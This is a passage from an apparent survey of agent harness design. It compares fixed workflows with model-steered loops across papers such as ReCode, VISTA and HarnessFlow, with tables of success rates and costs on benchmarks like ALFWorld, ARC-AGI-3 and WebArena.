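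NVIDIA's *Auto Discover /skills for Robots*, the project page for ASPIRE, still lists the fixed set of commands as a limit on what the robot can do. The practice is also harder to arrange on a real robot, which needs a reliable way to detect success and a safe way to start again, whereas a simulator can reset the scene and report success exactly.

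## Fixed stages or a loop the model steers

Outside code decides which step comes next in SPRING and Voyager, while the model decides in a ReAct loop. Thea mixes the two, because its model chooses the commands but can't skip the checks.

Fixed stages take little compute when a person can write the decisions down as rules. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) tests the parts of an agent for a version of Battleship separately. Planning rules in ordinary code raised its win rate by 24.1 points over a version that only tracked where the ships might be, and they needed no model calls. A further layer let the model revise the plan, but it was used on only 4.3% of turns and didn't reliably help. The test covered just 54 games, and the rules of Battleship never change. In a less predictable setting such as a kitchen, a pipeline that always prompts the model for a plan, a program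 and a repair will prompt it for a plan to fetch a plate even if the plate is already on the stove.

A model that steers its own loop can drop a plan as soon as an observation contradicts it. However, each decision requires another model call with a longer context, and nothing stops the model from repeating itself or quitting early. Requiring certain steps adds a fixed overhead to each action and protects only against errors those steps can detect.

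### Plans that stay unfinished until the agent reaches them

*ReCode* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that most agents make decisions of a fixed size. A ReAct agent chooses one small action at a time and doesn't look far ahead. An agent with a separate planner writes a complete plan first, which can become outdated when the environment differs from what the planner expected. Yu and colleagues treat a plan such as "prepare breakfast" as a larger version of an action such as "crack an egg", and write both as Python function calls. An action such as `run("open fridge 1")` runs immediately, while a plan such as `prepare_breakfast()` calls a function that isn't defined yet.

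The algorithm has four steps:

1. Code wraps the task and the first observation in one unwritten function, `solve(instruction, observation)`.
2. The model writes the body of that function, which can contain actions, further unwritten functions, or both.
3. An executor runs the body line by line and sends each action to the environment. When it reaches an unwritten function, it pauses, has the model write the body, and runs that body before moving on.
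4. The task ends when the executor has worked through every function.

For the plate, the model's first answer might be:

```python
find_plate()
take_plate()
put_plate_on_stove()
```

When the executor reaches the first line, the model might write:

```python
obs = run("go to countertop 1")
if "plate" not in obs:
    obs = run("go to cabinet 1")
```

The model writes `take_plate()` only after this search, when `obs` already contains what the agent found. In *Code as Policies* the model also filled in missing functions, but it wrote all of them before the program ran. In ReCode, the model therefore determines how finely to plan, while the code determines when to call the model for more code.

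At each call the model sees the current variables but not the history of the run. This keeps prompts short, but the model loses any observation it doesn't save in a variable. If a piece of code crashes, the model gets the error message and rewrites that piece. Yu and colleagues also limit how deeply functions can nest. On a science game, GPT-4o mini scored best with a limit of 8 levels and did worse with much deeper nesting, probably because it split the task into too many fragments.

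They compared ReCode with four other methods in three text environments: ALFWorld, WebShop, and ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. CodeAct is a ReAct-style loop that writes Python instead of named actions. AdaPlanner writes the whole action sequence first and revises it after feedback, and ADaPT splits a task into parts when it needs to and gives each part to a ReAct agent. These are average rewards, in percent:

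| Model | ReAct | CodeAct | AdaPlanner | ADaPT | ReCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 47.4 | 43.9 | 50.3 | 35.7 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 | 40.9 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66.4 | 42.3 | 54.2 | 33.4 | 69.2 |

Writing code can't explain ReCode's lead, because CodeAct also writes code and did worse than ReAct with every model. ReCode was also cheaper, costing about a fifth as much per run as ReAct with GPT-4o mini.

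ReCode's lead over ReAct shrinks from about 14 points to 2.8 with DeepSeek-V3.1, the model that did best with ReAct. The remaining lead comes entirely from WebShop, where ReCode scored 55 and ReAct 23. In ScienceWorld, ReAct beat ReCode by 18 points on familiar tasks and 12 on unfamiliar ones.

The gap was larger on a simulated robot arm, with 50 attempts per task. Gemini 2.5 Flash pulled a cube to its target in every attempt with ReCode, in 44% with *Code as Policies*, and in 30% with ReAct. GPT-4o mini picked up a cube in 78% of attempts with ReCode, 34% with *Code as Policies*, and 0% with ReAct.

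### Free reasoning with better eyes

*VISTA* (Han, Hu et al., 2026) gives the model more freedom than ReCode does. Its main test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by trying things. An agent earns full credit for a level if it needs as many actions as people playing for the first time, and less if it needs more. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more.

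In VISTA, a single agent plays each game. Every turn it receives a picture and the available actions, reasons in ordinary language, and calls `play` to act. The harness stores every frame in its original form. The model can use `inspect` to enlarge part of any earlier frame or compare several frames, and `read_pixels` to get exact colour values. It can also keep two note files, one for what it has learned about the game and one for the current situation. All of this is optional, and the harness does not control when the model looks back or what it thinks about.

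With the benchmark's official harness, Claude Opus 5 scored 40.68 and GPT-5.6 Sol 13.33. With VISTA they scored 100.00 and 99.00. Opus 5 completed all 25 public games with 57.4% fewer actions than the human players. However, the official runs had tighter limits on actions and time, and Opus 5 ran at a lower reasoning effort. Han and colleagues therefore added the parts one at a time for GPT-5.6 Sol:

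| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with the screen as a grid of numbers | 13.33 |
| Pictures instead of numbers | 47.32 |
| Looser limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation | 65.82 |
| Two note files | 70.05 |
| Stored frames and `inspect` | 94.10 |
| `read_pixels` | 99.00 |

The visual tools account for 29 points, mostly by letting the model look again at what it had already seen. Berman and colleagues' cursor had a similar effect on a robot arm, where measuring a distance helped more than extra reasoning. Pictures mattered less once the other parts were in place, since the full harness did about as well with number grids in place of pictures, though it used more than twice as many tokens.

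Systems that have the model write a program to represent the game do just as well. One of them, Tycho, scored 100.00 with both models, so we can't tell from these games whether free reasoning or writing programs works better. The games were also public before the models came out, so they may have been in the training data. When Han and colleagues redrew the games in 3D, the score fell to 84.12, and the agent needed far more actions.

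### The same model inside and outside a workflow

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, compare the two kinds of control more directly. Their agent follows written directions through simulated buildings with two tools. `observe()` returns a picture from the front camera, and `step()` moves the agent forward, turns it, or stops. It has no map or depth readings, and no signal when it bumps into something. They also ran strong models inside SmartWay and O2C-Nav, two earlier systems with hand-designed workflows. These are success rates on the same 100 routes:

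| Model | SmartWay | O2C-Nav | Model steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 54% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 69% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 62% | 83% |

GPT-5.5 did slightly better inside the workflows, though the difference may be chance. The two stronger models did 13 to 21 points worse inside them. The workflows differ from the simple loop in more than who controls the steps, but SmartWay, at least, gives the model extra help from a trained network that uses views from all around the agent to suggest places to walk to.

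Zhou and colleagues then tested that network by itself. When the agent could move only by choosing one of the suggested places, Qwen3.5-4B's score rose from 5% to 43% and GPT-5.5's from 46% to 67%, while the scores of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 changed by two points or less. Strong models benefited more from the suggestions when they could also make ordinary moves. Claude Fable 5 scored 68% without the suggestions, 69% when it had to use them, and 77% when it could choose. Opus 5.5's score rose from 82% to 86%, with 41% fewer model calls, and reached 88% when optional mapping tools were added.

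*Embo-Harness* reports a similar pattern for robot arms, in 60 attempts per setting. A frontier model working alone succeeded in 90% of attempts. Success fell to 58% when the model selected trained robot policies to do the work, but rose to 97% when it could refine their movements. Refining was the slowest option, taking about 15 minutes compared with 10.5 for the model alone.

Machine-learning competitions, where agents work entirely on a computer, give further evidence. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, started with a model that could only reply with a script and receive error messages. Letting it explore files and run code itself produced the largest gain by far. They then had outside code choose which earlier solution to improve next, and found no significant difference between four search strategies. A single long session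 in which the model organised its own search won medals more often than any of the four.

That simple agent matched or beat four elaborate harnesses with every frontier model, given the same time and hardware. It lost only to one harness, with Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, and that difference could be due to chance. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training models as coding agents now does much of what the harness used to do. In their logs, the agent alternated on its own between trying unusual techniques and refining what already worked.

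### Plans and checks for a fixed model

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) measures what individual parts of a harness add. Its agents handle simulated customer service for a shop, looking up orders and making changes such as refunds. For each task, some runs included a hand-written plan. Others included a sham plan, made of shuffled words from the shop's policy and matched to the real plan in length, to control for the possibility that any extra text changes the model's behaviour.

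Across 265 matched pairs of runs with four models, the real plan raised success by 7.2 points compared with the sham plan (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). The gain was 13 points on complex tasks and 2 on simple ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen Turbo gained about 13 points each, while Kimi lost 1.5, although Qwen and Kimi had almost the same success rate without a plan. Nobody recorded how much the plan writer knew about the correct solutions, so some of the gain may come from information an ordinary planner wouldn't have.

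Zhang and colleagues also tested a forced check. After the agent finishes, the same model reads the last few messages and accepts or rejects the result, without access to the shop's database. It rejected 61% of the wrong results and 17% of the correct ones. The share of runs that ended with an accepted wrong result fell from 57% to 21%. The check can't raise the success rate, because it runs after the work is done and doesn't trigger a retry. It also can't undo a refund the agent has already made.

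They express the value of a harness, compared with a minimal one, as

$$NV = V\,\Delta P + L\,\Delta F - \Delta C$$

where $V$ is the value of a successful task, $\Delta P$ the gain in the success rate, $L$ the loss from accepting a wrong result, $\Delta F$ the reduction in how often that happens, and $\Delta C$ the extra cost per task. The check reduced wrong acceptances by about 37 points and cost $0.008 per task. Even with no gain in success, it pays for itself if a wrong acceptance costs more than about two cents. The formula ignores the cost of rejecting correct results, though, and in a smaller test with airline bookings the check rejected 41% of those.

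A harness that combined plans, checks, repair, memory and tool-use rules succeeded in 36% of runs, against 38% for the minimal harness, and cost about five times as much. The two groups of runs weren't matched, so the small difference in success means little, but the extra cost is clear.

Other forced steps can matter more than checks. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested their own harness, Mingbird, with models small enough for a home computer. Mingbird runs six checks before it accepts that a task is finished. Turning off all six changed the average score by at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is within chance. Removing one rule that blocks repeated actions lowered the smallest model's score by 0.41. Small models often got stuck. Across all five harnesses in the study, 127 of 357 runs produced none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally,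 as if the work were done.

*Embodied-Harness* (2026) reports that success on long simulated robot tasks fell from 59.5% to 43.0% without the harness's reflection step, and to 32.1% without its short-term memory.

### Harnesses that a model writes

A model can also design the fixed stages. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a program that can call a language model and some tools but contains no strategy. The program attempts 200 training tasks. When it fails, a record shows which functions ran, and a stronger model may rewrite only those functions or add a few new ones. The stronger model works on several failures at once, which encourages general repairs over special cases. The program is periodically tested on 50 separate tasks, and if its success rate has fallen, the code returns to the last good version.

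The finished program uses ordinary code wherever it can and calls a model only for judgements about meaning. These are the results on WebArena-Verified, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, compared with a plain loop in which the model picks every tool call:

| Model running the agent | Success, plain loop | Success, grown harness | Model calls per task, plain loop | Model calls per task, grown harness |
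|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 30.0% | 45.3% | 26.3 | 3.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.7% | 44.7% | 22.3 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.7% | 45.3% | 37.8 | 5.4 |

Model size made almost no difference, because the code handled most of each task, with separate routines for shopping, Reddit and map tasks. The code could do less of the work on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, where the grown harness reached 49% with the largest model and 29% with the smallest. On that benchmark, gpt-oss-20b did no better with the grown harness than with the plain loop. Growing a harness also requires many similar tasks with automatic grading, and the resulting program may be of little use on other kinds of tasks.

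In *HarnessFlow*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent rewrite the whole harness. The system keeps every version in a tree. When choosing which one to improve next, it favours versions with high scores but also gives some weight to those it has rarely built on. After 15 attempts per benchmark, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.6% to 69.5% with GPT-5.4 mini. Codex, OpenAI's hand-built coding harness, scored 64.8% with the same model.

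A higher average success rate can hide a decline on harder problems. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) reports a case in which an agent succeeded more often on the first try with an optimised harness, but was less able to solve the harder problems than with the original. The optimisation had made the agent more reliable at tasks it could already do.

### Do stronger models need less structure?

Several results suggest that harnesses help stronger models less. Hong and colleagues repeated their search with the stronger GPT-5.4 on three of the benchmarks, and the new harness added 9.4 points, compared with 16.1 for GPT-5.4 mini. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote harnesses for weaker ones, and the best raised a score by 0.42 to 0.91. The gains shrank as the weaker model improved, because it had fewer errors left to correct and the harness could change answers that were already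 right.

*Beyond the Model* (2026) compares two elaborate harnesses for software repair with a minimal loop. OpenHands led the loop by 13.6 points with a weaker model and 5.5 with a stronger one, while SWE-agent's lead fell from 9.6 to 4.1. The lead didn't shrink steadily in every model family. Another harness, OpenCode, barely helped DeepSeek-R1, helped DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 more, and was almost level with the minimal loop on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

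Theory also gives a reason to expect the gap to narrow but not always close. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that a harness running a search can solve problems that a model writing only a short chain of reasoning cannot. In experiments, models trained to imitate a harness without using it performed worse than models of the same size that used it. Larger models, longer reasoning and simpler harnesses narrowed or closed the gap.

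Other results suggest the opposite. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tests three harnesses with five models on questions that require web searches and other tools. According to Wang and Huang, it preregistered the prediction that better models would depend less on the harness. But on the harder questions, the most capable model gained the most.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, found something similar in ALFWorld. Their basic harness describes each command in one line. A richer one also lists the commands that are possible at each step, and the richest adds fuller descriptions and a note of what the agent is carrying. These additions helped GPT-5 mini more than two much smaller Qwen models. The list of possible commands comes from the simulator, though, so a robot in a real kitchen would not have it. The richer harnesses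 supply information and leave the choice of action to the model, as VISTA does, so their success with a stronger model doesn't conflict with the poor results of imposed workflows.

*SO-101 Bench* (2026) compares ways for a model to control a robot arm, including direct tool calls, written programs, and programs that can also call a trained grasping policy. It concludes that the harness matters more than the choice of model. The better harnesses in this comparison add perception and movement skills as well as structure.

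Wang and Huang show how easily such trends can mislead. Their harness scored highest at all four model sizes, but they couldn't tell whether its advantage grew or shrank with size. If one competing harness fails with every small model, the advantage seems to grow with size. If the best harnesses get full marks on many tasks, it seems to shrink. A model from a different family in the middle of the range can create a peak in the advantage.

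Ordinary variation between runs is another problem. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses, then repeated the runs without changing anything. Switching harness changed about as many task outcomes as running the same harness again. There were exceptions, with OpenCode scoring 8 to 9 points lower on one model and 14 points higher on another. Depending on the model, the difference in cost between harnesses ranged from under 10% to three or four times as much. All three harnesses let the model steer, so these results provide little evidence about fixed stages.
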